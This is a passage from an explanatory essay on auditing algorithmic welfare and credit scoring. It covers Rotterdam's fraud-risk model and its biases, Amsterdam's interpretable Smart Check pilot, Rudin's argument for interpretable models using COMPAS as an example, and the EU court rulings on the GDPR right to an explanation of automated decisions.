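| Aged 28, did not move | 0.587 | 0.525 |
| Aged 28, moved | 0.537 | 0.537 |
| Aged 50, did not move | 0.463 | 0.475 |
| Aged 50, moved | 0.413 | 0.488 |

Having a child raises the first person's score, doesn't change the second's and lowers the other two. So the effect depends on the person, whereas the bank's loan formula gave every applicant two points for each extra year in a job.

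Rotterdam's trees contain at most 4,500 questions. At six seconds each, a reader could answer all of them for one recipient in seven and a half hours. She could then add up the resulting 500 small numbers, some positive and some negative, to get the right score. But she would still have no reason for the score, just as with the 2,000-word spam filter. Parenthood, for example, appears in many trees, each time combined with other questions.

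The city's list of inputs gives each one a relative importance, a measure of how much the trees rely on it. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) reproduces part of the list. Age ranks first at 100, the number of children 17th at 10.85, and being a woman 19th at 9.90. These figures do not show whether an input raises or lowers the score, so the reporters had to run the model to find out.

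### Changing one trait at a time

Braun and colleagues tested all 315 inputs in two ways. The simpler test compared real groups in the training data, such as men and women, and asked whether the model flagged them equally often:

P(flagged | woman) = P(flagged | man)

If the two probabilities differ, sex may not be the cause, since the women in the data might also be younger. For the second test, the reporters therefore made two copies of the data. They listed everyone as male in one copy and female in the other, left every other input unchanged and scored both copies. Any difference in the scores had to come from the input for sex.

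The reporters counted a person as flagged if the score was in the top 10 per cent for the training data, a threshold they took from the city's own code. In practice the city usually investigated fewer people, 1,000 to 1,500 a year, or 3 to 5 per cent of recipients, but the reporters got similar results with other thresholds.

| Trait | Comparing real groups | Changing only this trait |
|---|---|---|
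| Being a parent | Flagged nearly 1.7 times as often as the average | 1.09 times, for one child |
| Being a woman | Average score 0.01 higher than men's | Almost 0.02 higher |
| Not having passed the Dutch language requirement | Flagged almost twice as often as those who had | More than 1.5 times as often |

For parents, most of the gap disappears in the second test, so it comes largely from other things parents have in common, such as past relationships. For women, the gap widens, because being a woman raised the score but the women in the data also had traits that lowered it, perhaps better Dutch. An auditor who had only compared the groups would have overestimated the direct effect of parenthood and underestimated that of sex.

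About twenty inputs concerned language. When the reporters gave everyone poor Dutch, the model flagged about 2.2 times as many people as when they gave everyone good Dutch. When they gave everyone the profile of a migrant mother, it flagged over 26 per cent of the people in the data, more than five times the share it flagged when everyone had the profile of a single Dutch man.

Some of these invented people could not exist, such as someone with two children who is also marked as childless, so the reporters worked out more than 130 rules linking the inputs. Their profiles could still include unlikely people, such as a recipient over 60 with a toddler. The reporters repeated the tests on artificial data and mostly got similar results.

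Van Schie and colleagues argue that the city could have spotted the bias before using the model by reading the list of inputs against the history of Dutch welfare policy. They point out that almost none of the inputs has a direct causal link to fraud, and that none records how much money a person had received or whether she was entitled to it. Reading the list this way gives good reason to reject many of the inputs at the outset, but it predicts the model's behavior less reliably. Whether a recipient was single made little difference to the score, and someone who expected the model to penalize every migrant group would have been wrong about Turkish speakers, who were less likely than average to be flagged.

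### How often the checks found something

When Rotterdam checked people at random, it found some irregularity in about 21 per cent of cases. The city's internal evaluation rated the model 50 per cent better than random selection. If that means the model's checks found irregularities 50 per cent more often, they did so in about 32 per cent of cases. In 1,000 checks, the city would have found about 315 irregularities instead of 210, and would have called in about 685 people without finding anything.

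Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who reviewed one of the city's performance graphs for the reporters, called the model "essentially random guessing". That seems too harsh if, as the city claims in its privacy assessment, the model led to more stopped benefits and repayments from 2018 to 2021 than random checks or checks on a chosen theme. Such a gain could be worth having for an office with few investigators, but it might not justify the uneven burden on young people, women and people with poor Dutch.

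The city also claims in the same assessment that the successor will "by definition" do better than random selection, because its developers will train it on the results of random checks. Such training does not guarantee this, because a model can learn patterns that hold only for its training cases. Only a test on new cases can show whether it has.

### Rotterdam's response

Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said its own tests had led to similar conclusions. It had changed the selection of inputs four times before it stopped using the model in 2021. The city concluded that the language inputs were an unacceptable stand-in for a migrant background, though it pointed out that some people born in the Netherlands also have trouble reading and writing.

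For the model's successor, the city planned to train only on people it had selected at random, and to use "glass box" techniques so that staff could explain an individual's score. It would drop any input that had a correlation of 0.3 or more with a protected characteristic such as sex or origin, and look more closely at those between 0.25 and 0.3. However, several weaker correlations can add up. Ten inputs that each have a correlation of 0.2 with origin, and none with one another, would together have a correlation of 0.63 with it (the square root of 10 × 0.2²). The city also planned to compare the people the model selected with all recipients, which could reveal this problem. For example, if 40 per cent of recipients were women, 40 per cent of those selected should be women too.

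In Algorithm Audit's *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (2023), a committee that reviewed the inputs to Rotterdam's model accepts risk profiling for welfare checks under strict conditions. The committee would allow more inputs if the city used the checks less to look for suspects and more to offer help. Whether an input is acceptable would then depend partly on what the city does with the people it selects.

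### Where the labels came from

The reporters could calculate any score, but they could not find out how the city had chosen each past case used to train the model. Some cases came from random samples, and others came from anonymous tips or themed investigations, such as checks on all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood.

The way cases are selected for investigation can create a pattern where none exists. Suppose one in five recipients has broken a rule, among men and women alike. The city checks 1,000 men at random and finds 200 irregularities. It checks 1,000 women after tips from neighbours, half of which are right, and finds 500. In the training data, women then look two and a half times as risky as men, and a model trained on these cases will raise women's scores. Braun and colleagues describe the same danger but don't claim that it happened to women in Rotterdam. About half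 of the training cases had a fraud label, compared with 21 per cent in the random checks.

The training data contained only 52 people under 27, while a representative set would have included about 880. Age was by far the most important input, and moving it from one end of its range to the other raised the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, but the model had learned how age affected the youngest recipients' scores from very few people.

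Without the labels, the reporters also could not compare the model's mistakes across groups. They showed that it flagged more women, but not whether it was more often wrong about women. The labels would have helped only partly, because they recorded what investigators had found among the people they chose to investigate.

### What counted as fraud, and what caseworkers wrote down

The label was either "yes fraud" or "no fraud", but the city was looking for something broader than fraud. Welfare recipients have to report changes in their finances or living situation, and the city told the reporters that it wanted to discover such changes quickly and adjust the benefit. The city's privacy assessment uses the word *onrechtmatigheid*, which means that a payment was unlawful, whether or not anyone meant to cheat. A recipient who forgot to report a new flatmate and one who hid a salary could therefore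 end up with the same label. Serkan Soytekin, of the DENK party, later proposed a council motion asking the city to tell recipients explicitly that the checks are not fraud investigations.

Some of the inputs were equally hard to interpret because the city derived them from caseworkers' recorded opinions of a recipient's appearance, attitude, perseverance and ability to influence others. The reporters could change one of these entries and see how the score changed, but they could not know what the caseworker had seen or whether a colleague would have written the same.

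Even an empty field could affect a person's score. Caseworkers wrote fewer comments about the attitude of people with poor Dutch, and the missing comments slightly raised the score for the reporters' profile of a migrant worker. Another field stored each person's language as a number, with codes for 265 languages. The city admitted that it did not know what the code 0 meant, though many recipients had it and the model flagged them more often than average.

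### After the flag

A recipient invited to a check could not know whether the model had selected her, because the city also selected people at random and by theme. The official who carried out the check could not explain why she had been selected, because the city designed the process so that officials did not know which method had been used. This was a sensible precaution, since an official who knew about a high score might look harder for something wrong.

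Rekenkamer Rotterdam's *gekleurde technologie*, a 2021 report by the city's audit office, criticized how the city had organized its use of the model. Nobody had overall responsibility for the city's algorithms. The auditors could not trace what choices the city had made on ethical questions, and they found that recipients could not properly see what part the model had played in their invitation. The city accepted all six recommendations. It later carried out a privacy assessment of the successor model's development and promised a second assessment of its use, but excluded the checks themselves from both.

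Huyskes, in *The Machinery of Government*, calls this kind of opacity institutional black-boxing. She means that an organization's habits and choices hide how it uses a system, so that failures look like faults in the technology. Her evidence comes from Italy, where most of the public algorithms she came across were simple rules that anyone could have written out. One large agency refused an information request, saying it "did not use algorithms, only computer systems". Other officials apparently did not know that software they had bought contained an algorithm. Huyskes asks whether secretive institutions make the technology opaque, rather than the other way round.

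The case is strong for simple systems, but her method makes it look a little stronger than it is. She approached 35 people, of whom 14 agreed to an interview, and she treats the refusals as a finding, though busy officials turn down interviews for many reasons. The argument also doesn't cover all of Rotterdam's difficulties, because the model's 500 trees would be hard to interpret however open the city was. It does fit what happened after the model flagged someone, and on that point it has support from the audit office, which worked separately and could question the city directly.

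The reporters found a script in Rotterdam's code that tested whether people of a certain sex, age, district or relationship status were over-represented among the highest scores. The city confirmed that it had never used the script, and the handbook did not mention it, but anyone reading the code could reasonably have concluded that the city tested its model for this kind of bias.

### What each kind of access contributed

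Auditors often see only a system's outputs. In *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Stephen Casper and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors should also get the weights and what they call outside-the-box access, which covers training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. The Rotterdam audit had some of each, so readers can see which findings depended on which kind of access.

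| Access | What the reporters learned from it |
|---|---|
| Running the model on chosen inputs | How the score changes with sex, language, age or parenthood |
| Reading the code | Which inputs depend on one another, and that a bias test existed |
| Training data and internal documents | That there were 52 people under 27, that half the cases had a fraud label, and how accurate the model was |
| Answers from the city | That nobody had run the bias test or could explain language code 0 |

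The best-known results, such as the penalty for poor Dutch, needed only the first kind of access. The city could have kept the file and let the reporters submit as many invented recipients as they wanted. Having the file meant they didn't need permission for every test. It would also let an auditor look up the exact values at which the trees split, such as the number of days at an address. Testing alone could miss some of these, because the number of possible combinations of 315 inputs has 95 digits even if each input has only two values. Casper and colleagues mainly discuss large neural networks, where access to the weights matters more because it lets an auditor alter the model and carry out stronger attacks. In Rotterdam, documents and answers from staff added more to the audit than the inside of the model did.

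Outsiders rarely get this much access. *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023) describes attempts to get it in the United States. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a non-profit group, obtained contracts for a fraud-detection product that required the vendor to deliver validation tests. When the group asked for the results, the agencies stalled or called them confidential. In Michigan, a system wrongly accused tens of thousands of unemployed people of fraud, and a lawyer who represented some of them still did not know whether he had seen the actual algorithm. A 2021 bill would have had an independent expert audit the system, but it never got out of committee.

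Auditors with a right of access still cannot obtain tests that nobody ran or records that nobody kept. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, a Lighthouse Reports piece mainly about a later model in that city, reports that France's social security agency confirmed it had never audited its model for bias.

An audit therefore depends on what the organization recorded while it was using the system. A decision process is reviewable if its records let somebody check every stage afterwards, including the stages that people carry out. Rotterdam would have needed to record how each past case was selected and whether the investigator found a mistake or a deception. It would also have needed to keep each recipient's score, the reason for her invitation and the result of her check. Most of this is ordinary administration, and none of it requires understanding the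 model's 500 decision trees.

The records would also have to include old versions of the model. Rotterdam retrained it every year, and only 70 per cent of the inputs in the 2017–2018 version remained in the 2020–2021 version. The reporters received the last version. A woman whom the city called in during 2018 could enter her details into that version, but the score she got would not be the one that led the city to call her in.

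## Amsterdam's Smart Check: a model built to be readable

Rotterdam planned to replace its 500 decision trees with a "glass box" model whose scores staff could explain. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that anyone who uses models for such important decisions should likewise build an interpretable model, whose whole calculation a person can read and follow. She wants them to stop relying on post-hoc explanations, which a second method produces after an opaque model has given its output.

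She reasons that an explanation that matched the original model perfectly would be the original model, so nobody would need both. Any simpler explanation must be wrong for some people. If it agrees with the model in 90 per cent of cases, one person in ten gets a reason for a decision the model did not make, and cannot tell that this has happened.

A second model built to explain the first can mislead even when their predictions closely agree. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal record but not race. Because both are correlated with race in the data Rudin has worked with, an explanatory model could reproduce many of the predictions from race alone, and a man could be told that he scored high because he is black. That might summarize the predictions fairly well, but it would misdescribe the calculation. Her argument applies to approximations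 of a whole model, but a statement about one decision, such as which change would have reversed it, can be exactly true.

Rudin argues that opaque models are no more accurate than readable ones for data that come in tables with meaningful columns, such as age or number of arrests. Many engineers accept opaque models because they expect them to be more accurate. When Rudin helped to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms her team tried differed by at most 1 per cent in performance. The team gained much more by reading the results, which exposed data errors it could then correct. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team entered a readable model instead. It won a prize, and she reports that the black boxes performed no better.

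She suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would require organizations that introduce a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

### Three rules against a commercial risk score

The best-known evidence comes from American courts, many of which use a commercial tool called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, defendants answer 137 questions, including whether their parents ever went to jail, and the software returns scores from 1 to 10. Equivant, which owns COMPAS, keeps the formula secret.

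In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) compared COMPAS with much simpler predictors. They recruited 400 people online and asked each to predict, from short descriptions, which of 50 real defendants would commit another crime within two years. According to *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, the participants were right 62 per cent of the time and COMPAS 65 per cent. A linear formula with only two features did nearly as well as COMPAS. None of these results is impressive, since someone who answered "no" every time would have been right in 52 per cent of cases in a version of the data used in *Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning*, where 3,743 of 7,214 defendants did not reoffend.

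In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant objected that most of the 137 answers play no part in the risk score and that the researchers had no independent sample. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* reports that repeating the experiment with people gave nearly identical results, but that algorithms beat people in three other datasets.

Elaine Angelino, Rudin and three colleagues went further than a two-feature formula with a method called CORELS, which searches for the best short list of rules. It looks for the list with the lowest cost:

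Cost = share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules

The number λ (lambda) sets the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, a rule must reduce the errors by at least one percentage point to earn its place. A list of three rules that is wrong in 33 per cent of cases costs 0.33 + 0.03 = 0.36. A list of ten rules that is wrong in 30 per cent costs 0.40, so the method prefers the shorter one. On COMPAS data from Broward County, Florida, it took under a minute to find this list:

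1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Rudin reports that this list produces false alarms and missed cases about as often as COMPAS. A lawyer who reads the list can object that it predicts an arrest for every 19-year-old man, even one with no record. The rule has some support, since 173 of the 220 defendants aged 18 to 20 in the data described above reoffended, but 47 did not. The lawyer can also see that the list does not use the seriousness of the present charge. Rudin says COMPAS leaves it out too, and suspects that many judges do not know this.

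The comparison supports her argument about secrecy more than her argument about complexity. As she notes, experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, and it would apparently count as interpretable if equivant published it. *Machine Learning and Criminal Justice*, a review of studies that predict reoffending, provides better evidence that simple learned models can match complex ones. In the review, logistic regression, which weights and adds features much as the bank's loan formula did, performed about as well as random forests, which combine many decision trees.

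### Fifteen curves and a sum

Amsterdam gave the idea a harder test by building a readable model, Smart Check, and using it on live welfare applications. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published a joint investigation of the model in June 2025. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the Pulitzer Center's reprint of the magazine's feature, traces the design back to 2019.

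When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can send the application to investigators, who may demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. Investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the first screening, flag fewer people and find more errors. It hoped to save 2.4 million euros a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

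Smart Check is an explainable boosting machine. Like Rotterdam's model, this type adds up many small trees, but each tree may ask about only one feature, or sometimes one pair of features. All the trees for a feature therefore add up to a single curve, which an official can print on a page. The formula is:

Total = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅) + any pair terms

Here b is a constant, each x is the applicant's value for one feature, and each f is the curve that turns this value into a number. The formula from the Rotterdam example then turns the total into a score between 0 and 1. Smart Check used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, the number of addresses on file and any earlier welfare claims. It flagged applications that scored above 0.56.

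An invented version with three features shows how it works. Its constant is −0.20, and its curves are simple enough to write as steps.

| Feature | First step | Second step | Third step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses on file | One: −0.15 | Two: +0.10 | Three or more: +0.35 |
| Assets | Under €1,000: +0.05 | €1,000 to €5,000: −0.10 | Over €5,000: +0.30 |
| Earlier welfare | Never: +0.10 | Over a year ago: 0 | In the past year: −0.25 |

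One pair term adds 0.15 for people who have three or more addresses and have never received welfare. A woman with three addresses, 600 euros and no earlier welfare has a total of −0.20 + 0.35 + 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.45. Her score is 0.61, so the model flags her.

She then notices that one of the three addresses is a duplicate, because a clerk spelled her street two ways. Correcting the count to two also removes the pair term, so her total falls to 0.05 and her score to 0.51, below the threshold. She needed only the table and her own file to find the mistake and show that it mattered. Nobody could make such a table for Rotterdam's model, because the effect of one input depended on many others.

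A short list of features also means fewer entries to get wrong, as Rudin points out in her criticism of COMPAS. If each entry has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, about 14 per cent of files with 15 entries will contain a mistake. With Rotterdam's 315 inputs, about 96 per cent would.

### Four ways to count a wrong flag

The city left gender and nationality out of the model and tried to avoid stand-ins such as postcodes. Its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all reviewed the project and approved. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients, advocates and others, did not approve. Its criticism led the city to use fewer features and to drop age, but in March 2022 the council still asked the city to end the experiment. It argued that the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3 per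 cent of applications are fraudulent.

People also had to check the model's flags. According to the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, titled *Researchworthiness* in the machine-translated English version, one official checks whether a flagged application deserves investigation, a second investigates, and a third decides.

Even without nationality as a feature, the model could treat nationalities differently through correlated features. Lighthouse Reports compared Dutch and non-Dutch applicants under the city's original model on four measures.

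| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.86% | 43.88% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on three of the measures, but the model's flags were wrong more often for Dutch applicants. The city chose to equalize the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

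That choice affects the other measures. Suppose the city gets wrongly flagged applicants to 15 per cent of all applicants in each group, but the model still flags 35 per cent of Dutch applicants and 50 per cent of the others. The flag is then wrong for 43 per cent of the flagged Dutch applicants (15 divided by 35) and 30 per cent of the flagged non-Dutch ones. The table also implies that about 53 per cent of Dutch applicants and 40 per cent of non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate. Among these people, the model would wrongly flag 28 per cent of the Dutch and 37 per cent of the others, while still meeting the city's standard of fairness.

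### Reweighting the past cases

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also examined its caseworkers' decisions, which organizations rarely do before they introduce such a system. The caseworkers, by contrast, more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

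To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. In an invented example, investigators judged 20 of 50 past applicants with a Western nationality worth investigating, and 30 of 50 with a non-Western nationality. The city could count each of the 20 as 1.25 cases and each of the 30 as 0.83. Among the applicants with nothing to investigate, it would count the 30 Western ones as 0.83 each and the 20 non-Western ones as 1.25. Each of the four groups then counts as 25 cases, so nationality no longer predicts the label. A feature that mattered mainly because it correlated with nationality should now get a flatter curve.

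After the reweighting, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20 per cent better than caseworkers at identifying applications that deserved a closer look. Men remained more likely than women to be wrongly flagged, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. The city did not notice the wider gap because it had not checked whether applicants had children.

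### The live pilot

Nearly 1,600 applications went through Smart Check in the pilot between spring and late summer 2023, though sources differ slightly on the dates. The Pulitzer Center article describes caseworkers screening the same applications in parallel, but Lighthouse Reports writes that the model had fully replaced their screening. If it had, the city could no longer compare the model's bias with that of its staff.

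The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, although it was meant to flag fewer, and it was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. It was also biased in a new direction. Women were 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said that the city could not definitely rule out discrimination. He and others wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later told the city council that he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with so much bias. The city estimates that it spent 500,000 euros on the project, plus 35,000 euros for Deloitte.

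The model probably flagged too many people because over half of its training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of the people they dealt with. If 7 per cent is close to the true share, and new cases otherwise resemble the old ones, the woman with a score of 0.61 has only about an 11 per cent chance of deserving investigation. Lighthouse Reports thinks that the threshold was too low and that the city could easily have raised it. Someone who studied only the curves would not have discovered this, because the curves could all have the right shape even if every score was too high.

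The change in bias is harder to explain. The reweighted model had appeared fair across nationalities on the earlier applications, and the city used the same model in the pilot. The cause must therefore lie in who applied, in how investigators judged them, or in chance. Chance could plausibly explain the gap between women and men. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 15 per cent of them and 12.3 per cent of the men, the rate for women would be 22 per cent higher. With numbers this small, a gap at least that large would occur in about one pilot in nine even if the model treated both sexes alike.

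The investigators' judgment determines which flags count as wrong, and the city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation. If investigators were more lenient with Dutch applicants during the pilot, the model would appear to have become biased against the Dutch even though it had not changed. As in Rotterdam, the labels recorded what officials had concluded about the people they investigated. If those conclusions are doubtful, a curve fitted to them is doubtful too, however easy it is to read.

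### What readability contributed

Because the list of features was short, people could argue about specific ones. Welfare recipients with no technical training could object to the use of age, and the city removed it. The reporters could build an imaginary applicant and see what each fact about her added to the score. They also had several versions of the model, whereas in Rotterdam they had only the final one.

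But the findings on bias came from counting flags and outcomes in each group, not from the curves. An auditor can do this for any model if she has the outcomes. European privacy law prevented the city from handing over individual records, so Lighthouse Reports sent its tests to officials, who ran them and returned the totals. In *The Limits of Ethical AI*, Lighthouse Reports says this arrangement was a first, as far as it knows. The newsroom had to trust that the city reported the totals correctly. The city also could not reproduce its own split of the past cases into training and test sets, so even this unusually open project had gaps in its records.

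The public register is less informative. Its entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use. The entry still contains the claims that the model assesses applications better than staff and treats groups more equally, and it omits the pilot's results.

### Many readable models

Rudin's explanation for why accurate interpretable models exist raises a difficulty for her case. With a limited set of past cases, many models that take different forms are usually about equally accurate. She calls these models the Rashomon set and argues that a large set probably includes one that people can read. Such a set may well include hundreds of readable models. *Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning* generated 350 nearly optimal logistic regression models from COMPAS data using only six yes-or-no features.

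Two such models can be equally accurate and still treat the same person differently. If models A and B each misjudge 200 of 1,000 past applications but share only 120 of those errors, they disagree on 160 applications. An applicant whom A flags and B would have let through can read all of A without learning why the city did not choose B. Any reason lies in decisions people made while building the system, which is the outward version of the claim about black boxes.

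But the same fact also gives her an argument. If B is as accurate as A, the city cannot say it needed A for accuracy, and it is free to pick whichever model spreads wrong flags more fairly. Rudin similarly notes that experts can choose the model they find easiest to interpret. Amsterdam used reweighting to look for a fairer model of this kind, and it seemed to have succeeded until the pilot. A city that chooses a model because it was fair to past applicants has to keep checking whether the model is fair to new ones.

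### Whether to profile applicants at all

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, warned officials that reweighting by nationality might still leave migrant women, or those in certain postcodes, worse off, and that such effects would be hard to detect. He also questioned whether a city may use data on past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do, an objection that making the model more readable would not answer. He would have preferred an algorithm that looks for people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied.

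Many recipients seem to share his doubts. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports on a study of benefit recipients' views on AI in welfare decisions. A hypothetical right of appeal raised their trust only slightly and did not change their basic rejection of such systems.

Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that stopping it was also a decision, since the city went back to caseworkers whose choices its own analysis had found to be biased. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why people hold software to a higher standard than officials, whose bias nobody had systematically tried to correct. This is a fair criticism of the city but a weak argument for Smart Check, which did no better than caseworkers at finding problems and sent more people to investigators. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had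 postponed it several times by June 2025.

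## An Austrian credit refusal: what the person must be told

A mobile telephone operator in Austria refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria that had found her creditworthiness insufficient. She had nothing like the printout of Smart Check's curves that an official in Amsterdam could use to show an applicant how her score came about. Her attempt to learn why she was refused went through two Austrian courts and then to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court. The facts below come from the CJEU's judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), in which the judges call her CK.

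CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". This phrase comes from Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 15 lets people ask an organization for the personal data it processes about them, and point (h) lets them also ask how any automated decision works. The company went to court, arguing that it did not have to tell her more than it already had because of a trade secret.

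The company lost in October 2019. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and the Federal Administrative Court found that she could not understand her score from this. Suppose a company awards up to 50 points for age and up to 50 for address. A customer told that the two count equally still does not know how many points her address earned.

CK won her case but still did not get the information. The City Council of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, rejected her request, saying that the company had already done enough, although it had told her nothing new since losing. CK sued again, and the Administrative Court in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what the company owed her. The expert wanted the company to disclose the data it had used about her, the mathematical formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the ranges within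 which different data receive the same value. So that CK could check this information, the company would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The Vienna court had reason to want a check on the information CK had received, because that information, including a score, showed very good credit standing, while the actual profiling had led to a refusal for a payment of 10 euros a month. In February 2022 the court asked the CJEU how much disclosure the GDPR required. The CJEU suspended the case that December to decide a German one first.

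### When a score counts as a decision

In the German case, the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a credit agency. She asked SCHUFA to give her its data on her and to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner declined to order SCHUFA to do more.

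SCHUFA's last point was a serious legal defence, because the strongest rights in the GDPR apply only if there is a decision. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. Exceptions cover decisions that a contract requires, a law authorizes or the person has explicitly agreed to. The person keeps certain safeguards even then, and where the exception is a contract or consent, these include at least the right to have a human intervene, to give her view and to contest the decision.

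If the lender alone made a decision, the agency would not have to explain its logic. The lender might have to explain it, but would not have the information. The loan applicant in the first section went back and forth between her bank and the credit bureau in this way.

The CJEU closed much of this gap. It held that calculating a score is itself a decision when a lender "draws strongly" on the score. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse credit in almost all cases. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) points out that this was the Court's first interpretation of Article 22. The ruling also treats the article as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it, so an agency may calculate such a score only if one of the exceptions applies.

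The gap remains for scores that affect the result without determining it. The applicant in the first section had 400 points from the bureau, and she would have got her loan with the same score if she had had 1,400 euros more a month. A court might therefore conclude that the bureau's score did not play the "determining role" the CJEU described. The bank's automatic refusal would still be a decision, but the bank would have to explain a total score whose largest component it bought from the bureau.

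### What the company has to explain

The CJEU returned to CK's case in 2024 and ruled on 27 February 2025. It first interpreted the word "meaningful", which is closer to "useful" in the Dutch version of the GDPR and to "relevant" in the Romanian one. The court held that these meanings are complementary, so the information must be useful and relevant as well as intelligible. It also reasoned that the information must help a person understand the reasons for a decision, because otherwise she cannot properly contest it and her right to do so would fail to protect her.

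The Court read Article 15(1)(h) as giving "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result, although neither Article 15 nor Article 22 mentions an explanation and the word appears only in recital 71, part of the preamble. A company must explain, concisely and accessibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. The person must be able to tell which of their data the company used.

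The Court also ruled that a company does not comply by sending a complex mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company that met the usual demand to open the algorithm by giving CK everything and leaving her to read it would therefore still be breaking the law. The ruling does not prevent a court from ordering the formula as well. A formula as short as the bank's single line might be acceptable, because the Court objected only to complexity.

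A company cannot refuse to explain a decision because its system is too complicated. The words "actually applied" make this duty demanding. Rudin warned that a simplified account of a model gives some people a reason the model did not use. On a strict reading, those people have not received the explanation the GDPR requires. A company that cannot truthfully summarize its model could switch to an interpretable one or make a narrower statement that is true of the one decision. The Court suggested such a statement when it said the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data "would have led to a different result".

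The CJEU told the Vienna court that if the company had withheld the profile on which the operator relied, CK was entitled to see it. The company would also have to explain why that profile differed from the result it had sent her. The ruling came more than five years after CK first won, and it did not decide her dispute. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release, explains that the national court must decide it in line with the ruling.

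### Trade secrets and other people's data

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if that access would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that a country cannot settle the matter in advance. A company that claims a secret must show the material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to other people's personal data, such as the year of scores that the Vienna expert wanted for comparison.

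The European compromise differs from the one in Houston, where American due process law let the company keep its secrets but put the school district's use of the scores in doubt. In Europe, a neutral body reads what the public cannot, an arrangement similar to the one Cofone and Strandburg recommend. This reduces the opacity more for the judge than for CK, who may have to accept an assurance about the parts she never sees.

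Its value also depends on the body that reads the material. The Vienna court needed an outside expert just to list what CK should receive. The commissioner in Hesse had looked at SCHUFA and seen no reason to act. Neither example shows that authorities are incapable of the work, but a right that depends on an inspection protects people less when the inspector lacks time or skill.

The Court also separated checking the data from understanding the logic. CK's right to verify that her own data are correct comes from the opening words of Article 15(1), which entitle her to the data themselves. She can therefore find an error in her birth date even if the company explains its scoring badly, but an error in the calculation is harder to find. The Vienna court had asked whether the explanation must be full enough for CK to test it against the facts, and the CJEU answered only that it must describe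 what the company actually did. Somebody with access to the system still has to confirm that the description is accurate.

### Articles 15, 22 and 86 in late 2026

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would turn Article 22 from a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. A prohibition requires a company to find an exception before it automates a decision, whereas a permission lets it go ahead as long as it meets the conditions. The person affected is then more likely to have to show that the company did not meet them.

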